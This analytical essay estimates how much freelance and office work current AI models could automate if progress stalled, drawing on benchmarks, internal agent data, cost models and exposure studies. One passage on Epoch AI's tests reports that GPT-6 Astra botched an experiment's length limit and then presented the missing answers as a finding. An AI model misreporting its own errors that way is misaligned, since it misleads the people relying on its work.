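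The difference of 56 projects is far too large to be luck in the judging, and it is more than five times the gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, which included a better harness as well as a newer model. Harness work could in principle have recovered some of the loss, since it added 37 points on ARC-AGI-3, but no harness gain measured on freelance projects so far comes near 23 points. Part of the gap could still come from the setup, because Welingelichte Kringen does not report whether Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 had the same harness and spending limit.

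A stall in which methods stayed frozen might have made much less difference. If Anthropic made Fable 5.2 by training further with algorithms it already had, it could still have made the model during such a stall. A ranking can't show whether Fable 5.2 was made this way, because it records only the result.

The jump also came from a single model. The other four systems in the top five, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had pass rates between 17.1% and 21.3%. In November, a firm using GPT-6 Astra had a system with about half the pass rate of Fable 5.2 on this test.

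The Center for AI Safety says that the best rate has been doubling every three months. This fits the rise from 2.5% to 41.3%, which is about four doublings in a little over a year. It adds that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. Welingelichte Kringen objects that this is a forecast and that a percentage cannot pass 100. One more doubling would take the rate to 83%, after which it could not double again. The remaining projects will presumably also be the ones that AI has failed at longest.

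### Software as a judge

People have to judge every deliverable, which makes the index slow and expensive to run. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human judges with an AI agent that opened both deliverables and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers adjusted the agent's strictness until it passed roughly 3% of projects from four earlier systems, about the same share as people had. They then used it to judge two models that had not been part of that adjustment.

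| Model (July 2026) | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge overstated success almost threefold for GPT-5.5 and more than twofold for Opus 4.8. But it ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could still help to track progress.

The Center's explanation is that judging a project takes the same skills as doing it. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, when it should have rendered the picture from its 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry to notice this, and an agent that uses 3D software poorly will miss the problem.

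The judge passed 45 of Opus 4.8's 240 deliverables, and people passed 20. An employer who relied on the judge to filter finished work would therefore accept at least 25 deliverables that a client should reject, more than half of those it approved. The judge made these errors on real projects, and errors like them limit what retries can achieve. The critic in the July harness is also an AI agent and probably misses some of the same flaws.

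OpenAI had a milder version of the problem with GDPval, a test in which industry experts compare a model's work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. The Center for AI Safety notes that OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. OpenAI did not consider the grader a full substitute for the experts.

### Mostly right and still rejected

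Epoch AI tested six models on five kinds of task that its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, October 2026). It scored the models against the standards it applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to a model.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. But Hong and colleagues say that a manager would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision. They also warn that 65% does not mean the models are nearly two-thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier criteria. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

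In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. An employee who did this would have wasted the experiment and might have misled colleagues. In the graphic design task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's style and still produced a chart too crowded to read easily. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

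The 65% excludes a basic charting task, which the researchers removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. A test that drops each task once a model can do it will always show models falling short, even as the organisation automates more of its work.

A follow-up the next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested these two newer models and four others and found that none met the standard for employees. In the same month, then, Fable 5.2 matched the freelancer on 41% of projects and fell short of Epoch AI's own staff. The standards differ, since a freelancer's accepted work may have faults that a demanding employer would not accept. Epoch AI's tasks also depend on its house style and on what its researchers already know, and they cover only a few kinds of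 work at one research organisation.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which ranks agents on 122 professional tasks from 55 sub-industries, also shows a gap between partial and complete success. The best performer, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, earned 77.4% of the available credit but fully passed only 45.9% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, earned 71.6% and fully passed 43.4%. The benchmark uses tasks with verifiable results, which excludes much of the work that Epoch AI found hardest for models.

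### Gradual improvement, sudden success

A client accepts or rejects a whole deliverable, so steady improvement in a model can produce a sudden rise in the amount of work it can take over. If a project has ten requirements and the model meets each one independently with probability q, it meets all ten with probability q¹⁰.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
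| 65% | 1% |
| 84% | 17% |
| 91.5% | 41% |
| 99% | 90% |

On these assumptions, a rise of under eight points in how reliably the system meets each requirement would be enough to explain the jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. The index also has some direct evidence of hidden progress. Scale Labs has reviewers compare pairs of AI deliverables and turns the results into ratings like those used in chess. When the index launched, newer models were already earning steadily better ratings, even though nearly all their projects failed.

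Real requirements aren't independent, though. Gemini 4 Carbon met 77.4% of the requirements in the Snorkel tasks, so the ten-requirement model would predict that it passed about 8% of the tasks. It passed 45.9%, so its errors must be concentrated in some of them. Better reliability helps to finish a project with one small fault, but it does little for a project that the model does badly throughout.

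This makes the date when models stop improving unusually important. If they stopped just before many projects met the standard, engineers would have a large number of nearly finished deliverables, and small improvements to the harness might bring many of them up to the standard. If they stopped afterwards, engineers would be left with the harder projects.

### Success inside the AI companies

AI companies have the best records of agents doing ordinary tasks, since their own researchers use the agents every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often coding agents succeeded at tasks researchers had delegated to them, grouped by how long the work would take a person. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

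Success rates varied widely by kind of work. In OpenAI's breakdown, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories from August to October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

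According to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents succeeded at 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and evaluating models. This rate matters if methods stop improving, because Bricken and Douglas's forecast requires an enormous number of such environments. At 29%, people would still have to build most of them or repair what agents had built, even at OpenAI, whose engineers know the job as well as anyone.

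These records are also imperfect because the researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed as the agents improved. The success rates would rise without any change in the agents if people learned to hand over suitable tasks, and would understate progress if people delegated more ambitious ones. OpenAI's September figures also counted many tasks that had needed help as successes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that a person had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The November report describes the rates as covering work that agents completed on their own.

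The agents are useful despite these failure rates. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. But these researchers know better than most employers' staff what an agent can do, and their work is closer to the programming tasks on which AI companies have trained their models most.

Google published similar data with its Gemini 4 Argon model in autumn 2026. In the accompanying safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company concluded that AI had not significantly accelerated its AI research from end to end. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, with people still involved.

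### Horizons of minutes and horizons of hours

These success rates look poor compared with results on the best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on software tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and estimated the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model. Employers would usually want a higher success rate, and METR also publishes horizons for 80% success. Its 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, was about four hours.

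In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses the companies' own data to estimate the 80% horizon for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the tools that agents use. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

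A large part of the gap may come from how the two sources measure human time. METR's times come from skilled people who were new to the task, and Naam notes that a specialist who already knows the area might be up to ten times faster. If so, a nine-hour benchmark task could take that specialist 53 minutes, which would leave a threefold gap at OpenAI and a fourfold gap at Google. Much of the rest could come from the choice of tasks. Benchmark tasks need clear instructions and results that a computer can score, whereas a colleague's request may be vague or depend on something nobody wrote down.

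Requiring 80% success instead of 50% also shortens the horizon considerably. Horizons usually come from a curve on which the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall by a constant factor each time the task doubles in length. OpenAI's October success rates were 46% and 35% for groups of tasks with midpoints near 2.8 and 5.7 hours. These rates correspond to odds of 0.85 and 0.54, so the odds fell by only about a third when the length doubled. The resulting curve crosses 50% at a little over two hours. Reaching 80% means raising the odds from 1 to 4, which on such a shallow curve requires tasks about one-eighth as long.

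| OpenAI's agents | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly a coincidence, since he worked from fuller data and adjusted it. The calculation also extrapolates a long way from two data points. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes. But it shows how two accounts of the same data can differ so much. Naam emphasises that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew slowly over the summer and autumn, while OpenAI emphasises that success rates on longer tasks at least doubled. Both can be true, because agents improved a good deal on long tasks but still failed fairly often on short ones.

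A time horizon is not a meaningful measure on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken freelancers and found that success did not fall as projects got longer. If anything, it rose slightly. Models could produce digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they failed at transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game, which a skilled professional can do quickly. The pattern in OpenAI's results is similar but weaker. Doubling a task's length lowered success from 46% to 35%, while success ranged from 25% to 79% depending on the kind of work.

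A single model's success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 92% of its attempts at Kryukov and Petrov's programming tasks in Rails, a framework for building web applications. It met 65% of Epoch AI's criteria and passed 17.9% of the freelance projects. Any one of these numbers alone would give a very poor idea of what engineers could do with Fable 5.1 if no better model followed.

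Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41% of projects, but that figure gives a $200 logo the same weight as a month of architectural drawings, so the model's share of the work could have been much smaller. If success were still unrelated to project length, as it was in July, Fable 5.2 would also have covered roughly 41% of the freelancers' hours.

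## When is an imperfect system cheaper than a person?

Fable 5.2 failed nearly three in five of the freelance projects it attempted in November 2026. An employer could still save money by letting it try first and paying a person to redo the projects it fails. Whether this saves money depends more on the cost of finding out which attempts failed than on the price of the AI.

### The break-even success rate

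Suppose the AI attempts every task, somebody checks the result, and a person does the task from scratch if the AI has failed. Let a be the cost of an attempt, c the cost of a check, h the cost of having a person do the task, and p the AI's success rate. Trying the AI first is cheaper when

a + c + (1 − p) × h < h, or equivalently p > (a + c) ÷ h.

If a task costs $50 when a person does it, $2 when the AI attempts it, and $10 to check, the employer breaks even when the AI's success rate is 12 ÷ 50, or 24%. At that rate a person still has to do 76 of every 100 tasks, but the 24 successes save $1,200, which is what the 100 attempts and checks cost. If a check costs $35, the AI has to succeed 74% of the time to break even.

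The price of the attempt hardly matters in this example. Even if attempts were free, the break-even rates would only fall to 20% and 70%. Redwood Research estimates that frontier models do tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, which would be $1.50 on a $50 task. It says this share has not risen as models have improved, because the cost of running them has grown along with the length of the tasks. It concludes that cost is not an obstacle beyond capability. That is convincing for computing costs, but someone still has to check the work.

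Some work is much cheaper to check than to do. A shopkeeper can see at a glance whether she likes a logo that took a designer three hours. But checking a contract for missing clauses may take a lawyer nearly as long as drafting it. Automatic tests are cheap to run but not always cheap to make. When Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-Bench Pro, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 tasks that audits had flagged, or about two hours per task. In 141 of the original 731 tasks, the tests required something that wasn't in the instructions, so they could reject correct work. In another 34, the tests left part of the job unchecked or checked the wrong details. For example, one set of tests for a new data cache would have passed a function that never returned any data. An employer can spread the cost of a good test over thousands of similar tasks, but not over a job that comes up once.

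The formula also assumes that a failed attempt is worthless. If a person can repair it for $30 instead of starting again, the break-even rate with the $35 check falls from 74% to 57%. Epoch AI's staff would have sent much of the models' work back for revision, so repair is often the realistic case. But repairing a confused piece of work sometimes takes longer than starting again.

### Errors that pass the check

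Some wrong results get through. Let m be the share of failures that the check misses and L the loss from each one, such as a refund or a lost customer. The cost of a task is then

a + c + (1 − p) × [(1 − m) × h + m × L].

The table compares a $10 check that misses one failure in ten with a $35 check that misses one in fifty, again for a $50 task and a $2 attempt.

| Loss from each missed error | Break-even success rate, $10 check | Break-even success rate, $35 check |
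|---|---|---|
| $50 | 24% | 74% |
| $500 | 60% | 78% |
| $5,000 | 93% | 91% |

If an error costs $5,000, the careful check becomes the better choice, but with either check the AI has to be right more than 90% of the time to cost less than a person. A fair comparison also counts people's mistakes. If the employee makes a $500 error on 2% of tasks, using a person costs $60 per task including those errors, and with the cheaper check the AI's break-even success rate falls from 60% to 54%.

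A very reliable system also saves money because the employer can stop checking every result. Suppose a missed error costs $500. At a 95% success rate, a task costs about $17 with the $10 check and $27 without it, so checking is worthwhile. At 99%, it costs about $13 with the check and $7 without it. Raising the success rate by four points cuts the cost from $17 to $7, and about $6 of that saving comes from dropping the check.

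Such reliability is hard to reach on long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and the AI gets each one right 99% of the time, it gets all of them right 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). To finish 95% of such tasks correctly, it would need to get each step right 99.7% of the time. Adding a check halfway through can lower the cost. With a single $10 check at the end that catches every error, the 20-step task costs about $21. If the employer splits that into two $5 checks, one after step ten and one at the end, a person has to redo only the half that failed, and the cost falls to about $17.

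### The cost of fitting a system to a firm

So far the example has left out the cost of preparing the system. Economists often call a task exposed to AI if a system could do it in principle, whatever that would cost. In *Beyond AI exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) asked which tasks would be cost-effective to automate with computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. A general vision model recognises cars and cats, but a manufacturer that wants it to spot defects in its own parts has to collect examples, train the model further and keep it running. Because of those costs, a task can easily be exposed without being worth automating.

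Four of the five researchers returned to the question with new colleagues. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models firms as choosing how accurate to make the system, not only whether to buy one. The researchers identified 420 tasks in 263 American occupations that involve interpreting images, and surveyed 3,778 experts about how accurate the work had to be. They used training experiments to estimate how much data and computing power, and how large a model, each level of accuracy requires.

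Good performance can be fairly cheap, but near-perfect performance can cost orders of magnitude more. Researchers have estimated the benefit of greater accuracy by treating each task as a set of classifications and estimating how much uncertainty the model leaves for a person to resolve. A more accurate model leaves less uncertainty, so the person needs less time. A firm should stop improving the model when the next gain in accuracy would cost more than the working time it saves.

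For firms that build their own systems, it was worth automating only about 11% of the work in vision-exposed tasks, measured by pay. Most of the saving came from partial automation, in which a person still finishes the work. The share worth automating rose substantially when a single service supplied every firm that does the same task, and firms that adopted the service typically automated the large majority of the task.

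In any technology, a fixed cost favors whoever can spread it over more tasks. Suppose a person does a task for $50, and an AI succeeds at it 60% of the time, with each attempt costing $2 and a check that is always right costing $10. Each attempt then saves $18 on average. If connecting the system to a firm's records and writing the tests costs $90,000, the firm needs 5,000 tasks to earn that back. That takes ten years for a small firm with 500 such tasks a year, and about five weeks for a large one with 50,000. A platform that serves 1,000 small firms with one product could recover the same cost in a year at 18 cents per task. The platform's advantage shrinks if each firm needs a lot of custom work, as with training environments.

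Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT group behind both vision studies, applied the same reasoning to AI in general in an October interview, Lorica's *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs* (2026). He argued that the fixed costs of implementation favour larger firms.

The 11% is not an estimate for office work, because Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues measured costs only for vision. They argue that the same logic extends to language models, since these also improve at a diminishing rate. A language model starts with much more general ability than the kind of vision model they studied, and a firm can often adapt it with written instructions instead of training. This lowers the fixed cost, but the firm still has to pay for checking and for the last few points of accuracy, which are expensive.

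### Why prices could fall without better AI

Three developments could make the same quality of work cheaper even if models stopped improving. Chip makers could sell hardware that does more computation per dollar. Engineers could write serving software that lets each chip handle more requests. They could also use quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory.

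The third development is distillation, which means training a small model to reproduce what a large one does. Because it requires training, it would be available only if methods stopped improving but companies could still train new models. Clubic's *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* lists distillation and quantisation among the reasons for the recent fall in prices.

Most of the well-known price drops happened because a new model replaced an old one. The price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. Epoch AI's price records show that the $0.07 model was Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, which Google released almost two years after GPT-3.5. Unchanged models sometimes became cheaper too. GPT-3's price fell from $60 to $20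 per million tokens between November 2021 and September 2022, according to the same records.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the causes of falling prices. They studied open-weight models, which sell close to cost because any company can host them, and removed the effect of cheaper chips. The remaining fall was threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include distillation and better training data. Since the total fall was five- to tenfold a year, cheaper chips and fiercer competition together account for a factor of roughly 1.7 to 3.3 a year. Those could continue with frozen models, at least until competition has eliminated the sellers' profit margins.

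### How fast has the price of a fixed ability fallen?

Researchers give very different answers, mostly because they measure different things.

| What the researchers priced | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens from the cheapest model that reaches a given test score | Up to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Running a whole test at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
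| The cheapest way to reach a given score, counting every token used | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
| Tokens at constant ability, averaged over models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |
| Tokens from the same model | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.08-fold |

The first row comes from Epoch AI, which found that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. It warned that the fastest falls in its data were recent and might not last. The second row comes from Gundlach and colleagues. They priced the whole test because newer models often cost less per token but use many more tokens, since they reason at length before they answer. They also left out the years before April 2024, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

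*The Plunging Price of Thought*, a September 2026 report by Epoch AI's Luke Emberson and David Roodman, took a similar approach and produced the 13-fold estimate. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, OpenAI's o3, a model from spring 2025, cost about $0.30 per question to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a science test. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question. A buyer would save this much by always switching to the cheapest model, which few customers do.

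Emberson and Roodman's estimates also depend on how long an ability has existed. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the cost fell 66% a quarter when a level of performance was new, but 32% a quarter two years later, or 75-fold and just under fivefold a year. They suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until rivals catch up. If models were frozen during a stall, rivals could never catch up. Anthropic would then be under little pressure to cut the price of Fable 5.2, whose nearest competitors in November 2026 completed about half as many freelance projects.

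The last two rows come from Zhu (2026). *The Price of Intelligence* builds a price index like those that statisticians use for computers, combining 21,024 list prices with an estimate of each model's ability from its test scores. At constant ability, the price per token fell about 40% a year, with estimates from 29% to 59% depending on how Zhu handled errors in the ability scores. The whole fall came from new models that offered more ability at about the old price. Prices for the same model fell only 7% a year, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026.

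Zhu's August 2026 version also reported an index of the price per completed task. He withdrew it in November because he had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had applied it to every earlier month. In the revised version, the price per task rises 0.79 a year on a logarithmic scale in one calculation and falls 0.48 in another, and neither change can be distinguished from zero. His data include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's frontier of cheapest options, so he can't confirm or refute the 13-fold estimate. But he also tracked the cheapest token price among fairly capable models, which is closer to what Epoch AI measured. That price fell by only 37% to 57% a year, so the different definitions don't fully explain the disagreement.

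Zhu's 7% is the most useful of these numbers for a stall with frozen models, since no new models could enter the market. It may understate how fast prices would fall, because companies have little reason to cut the price of old models while they keep launching better ones, and list prices leave out discounts for large customers. Still, it suggests that prices would not keep falling tenfold a year after models are frozen. If only methods were frozen, distillation would continue and prices would probably fall faster.

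The cost of using the best models has meanwhile risen. Gundlach and colleagues found that running a frontier model on their tests cost 3 to 18 times more each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Agents also send many requests for every task. According to Clubic, the research firm Gartner expects the computing cost of a process built on agents to rise more than fivefold by 2028, even though models are becoming more efficient.

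### Would there be enough computing power?

Even if each task is cheap, there may not be enough chips to do millions of them at once. At Redwood Research's 3%, work that now earns $1 trillion in wages would need roughly $30 billion of computing, or $60 billion if failed attempts doubled the bill. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, or close to $40 billion a year. On this estimate, a few companies of Anthropic's size could supply the computing for several trillion dollars' worth of office work. However, the 3% applies to tasks that models complete only half the time, and Anthropic's spending also covers training.

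*If it can be done by AI, it probably will be*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts instead from a guess at how many tokens an AI would need to replace an hour of each kind of human work. It separately estimates that a frontier model uses 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations per million tokens. Epoch AI reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of two million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Suppose those chips ran day and night at a tenth of their peak speed and used 10¹⁸ operations per million tokens.

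| Kind of work | Assumed tokens per human hour | Full-time workers that one quarter's chips could match |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 100,000 | 30 million |
| Standard | 1 million | 3 million |
| Complex | 10 million | 300,000 |
| Expert | 100 million | 30,000 |
| Frontier research | 10 billion | 300 |

With the lower number of operations, every figure in the last column would be ten times as large. The essay's author admits the token figures came largely "out of thin air", so the table mainly shows how much the answer depends on the difficulty of the work. Computing power would not limit the automation of routine office work, but it could limit the automation of expert work if that really takes 100 million tokens an hour. The author thinks it would not limit expert work either, and expects it to limit automation only if many extremely valuable tasks need enormous amounts of it.

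Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because its measure of agent capacity also counts memory and the connections between chips. If models stopped improving, companies could also use the chips that now train new models to run existing ones. They might build fewer data centres, though, if investors no longer expected better models.

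### What a cheaper system could take over

Lower prices would help most with work that is expensive to attempt and cheap to check. The median project on the Remote Labor Index cost a freelancer's client $200. If an agent spent $150 on each attempt, the amount allowed for Fable 5 in the July tests, and checking the result took $20 of the client's time, the agent would have to succeed 85% of the time to break even. At $15 an attempt, it would have to succeed only 17.5% of the time. Fable 5.2's pass rate is 41%, so it would save the client money at $15 an attempt but not at $150.

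Cheap attempts are also valuable where a computer can test the answer reliably, because the system can keep trying. If a problem is worth $50 to solve and a model succeeds on 2% of independent attempts, it needs 50 attempts on average. These cost $100 at $2 each, but $10 at 20 cents each. Cheaper attempts would also make it worthwhile to automate more small tasks. If a clerk can sort an item for $1 and checking an AI's answer costs 20 cents, the AI must be right half the time to break even at 30 cents an attempt, but only 23% of the time at 3 cents. Some of these tasks would be work that no employer pays for today, such as reading every customer's complaint instead of a sample.

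Lower AI prices help much less when checking is the main expense. Even if attempts are free, the condition is p > c ÷ h, so a system that succeeds 41% of the time saves money only if checking costs less than 41% of what a person costs to do the work. Much legal, financial and research work fails that test because a careful checker has to repeat most of the reasoning. Using a second AI as the checker would lower the cost, but the AI judge in the freelance study approved more than twice as many projects as people did.

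A lower price also cannot supply an ability the model lacks. METR (2026) notes that the spending needed to reach a given score, a common measure of efficiency, is finite only if the model can reach that score at all. According to Epoch AI, earlier models could not do many of METR's software tasks with any amount of computing, and those tasks became possible only after more reinforcement learning. If models stopped improving in late 2026, cheaper computing would let many more firms use them for work they can already do some of the time, and for much smaller tasks. It would do little to automate work that depends on client relationships, unwritten local knowledge and expert judgement, which makes up much of the remaining office work.

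## What share of all work could existing systems take over?

Better harnesses, more training and lower prices matter only for work that AI can do, and economists have tried to estimate how much of the economy that is. They usually measure exposure, the share of tasks that AI could speed up or perform in principle. Published estimates range from about a tenth of work to more than two-thirds. The best-known sceptical forecast is that, over ten years, AI will replace about 5% of what people do.

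### How researchers score a task

Most exposure studies of American work start from O*NET, a government database that breaks each occupation into tasks, such as checking invoices against orders. Raters judge whether AI could help with each task. Researchers then average the scores within each occupation and across all occupations, weighting each occupation by its number of workers or their pay.

In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 rate tasks. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes GPT-4. A task counted as exposed if AI could at least halve the time a person needs, with no loss of quality. Raters separated the tasks a language model could speed up by itself from those that would also need software built around it, such as a tool to search a company's records.

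Suppose a payroll clerk has 20 tasks of equal length. A model alone could halve the time for three of them, and a model with suitable software could do the same for eight more. The clerk's exposure, the share of tasks whose time could be halved, is 15% without the software and 55% with it. If the eight tasks count half, because the software still has to be built, exposure is 35%.

"GPTs are GPTs" estimated that a language model alone could let workers do about 15% of US work tasks significantly faster at the same quality, and that software built on the model would raise the share to between 47% and 56%. Both figures assume the same model, so the comparison comes close to showing what engineers could do with frozen models, starting from GPT-4 in early 2023. By these estimates, most of what GPT-4 could contribute at work depended on software that other people had yet to write.

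A task with this kind of rating is still a long way from being automated. If AI halves the time for half of all tasks, people save a quarter of their hours and keep doing the rest. The raters also had to imagine the software, so nobody had tested whether it would work or what it would cost. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, but only 19% could have half or more affected.

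### Why the estimates differ so much

Later estimates vary mainly because researchers count different things. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (2026) cites two that often appear in the press. The McKinsey Global Institute estimated in 2023 that AI could automate 60% to 70% of the work people do, and the International Monetary Fund calculated in 2024 that 40% of the world's jobs would be meaningfully exposed to AI. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) weights American occupations by pay and finds 40% of labour income exposed, counting a task as exposed only if AI could do at least half of its components.

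According to Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn't triggered mass layoffs*, Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School and researchers at the consultancy Accenture used an AI model to analyse the tasks in every job category and found that AI could automate or augment 41% of those tasks in 2026. The Iceberg Index, which researchers at MIT and elsewhere published in late 2025, matches the skills that occupations require with what existing AI tools can do. It put the overlap at 11.7% of American wages.

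Anthropic's economists measured how people actually use AI, rather than what AI could do. Their measure, described in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), is the share of an occupation's working time spent on tasks for which people already use Claude significantly at work. Use that only assists a person counts at half weight. In late 2025 this observed exposure was 22% in office and professional occupations, 1% in all others and 14% overall. The measure leaves out other chatbots and tasks with little use, so it probably understates how much work involved AI.

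| Estimate | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 2023 | Work that AI could automate | 60–70% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, 2023 | Tasks AI could do in half the time, with added software | 47–56% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, 2023 | The same, for the model alone | 15% |
| Fuller and Accenture, 2026 | Tasks AI could automate or augment | 41% |
| International Monetary Fund, 2024 | Jobs with meaningful exposure, worldwide | 40% |
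| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | Labour income from exposed work | 40% |
| Observed exposure, late 2025 | Working time on tasks with significant use of Claude | 14% |
| Iceberg Index, 2025 | Wages for skills that AI tools can match | 11.7% |

A nurse might spend six of her 40 weekly hours on notes that AI could draft. A count of affected jobs includes her whole job, while a count of exposed hours includes 15% of it. If she spends two hours checking the drafts, AI has taken over 10% of her hours. The three estimates of 40% or 41% are therefore close mostly by coincidence, since one counts jobs, one counts pay and one counts tasks.

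None of these studies ran an AI system on the work and judged the result. The Remote Labor Index did this with freelance projects, and the best pass rate rose from 2.5% to 41% in about a year. Raters in 2023 may have marked tasks as exposed that no system could reliably finish until much later.

### Where Acemoglu's 5% comes from

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in 2024, starts from an assumption close to a halt in AI progress. In *Ne dőljünk be a mesterséges intelligencia körüli hype-nak* (2024), a column published by a Hungarian news site, he argues that nobody can say what AI will do in 20 or 30 years. He finds the next ten years easier to predict, because most of the economic effect in that time has to come from existing technology and improvements to it.

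His calculation relies on Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting. The theorem implies that AI raises total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) by roughly the share of tasks AI takes over multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical post on LessWrong, traces the two numbers behind the first factor. Acemoglu took the share of tasks that are exposed, about 20%, from ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and the share of exposed tasks worth automating, 23%, from the computer-vision study by Svanberg's group. Multiplying them gives 4.6%. For the saving, he used experiments with ChatGPT in writing and an AI assistant in customer service, which together suggested a 27% cut in labour costs, or 14.4% of the tasks' total cost. The productivity gain over ten years is then 4.6% × 14.4%, or about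 0.66%. He expected GDP to rise slightly more, perhaps 1% to 1.5%, because firms would also invest in the technology.

He still forecasts 5%, but his reason for the "quarter" has changed. In 2024 it was cost. MIT Sloan explains that a system might be able to do the other 75% of exposed tasks, but installing it could cost more than it saves. In July 2026 he restated the forecast in an essay for the first issue of The Humanist Review of AI, a magazine that Microsoft AI funds. According to Inc. Russia, he now expects that by the end of the 2020s AI will be able to do simple office and cognitive tasks, which make up about 20% of American work. He thinks firms will automate only a quarter of that in ten years, given how slowly electricity and computers spread. In MoneyWeek's *No need to run from the robots*, he combines the two reasons, saying that past technologies replaced people slowly because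 of the cost.

The change matters a great deal if AI stops improving. If three-quarters of exposed tasks are not worth automating, people will keep doing them until costs fall. If firms are just slow, they will eventually automate the rest, and the 5% that newspapers quote covers only the first decade. The final share could then be 20%, even with frozen models.

Acemoglu calls the number "no more than a guesstimate", according to Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*. The table shows how it changes when the other factors vary and his 14.4% saving stays fixed.

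| Work exposed | Share of that automated | Share of all work automated | Gain in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 40% | 25% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 40% | 50% | 20% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 100% | 20% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 7.2% |

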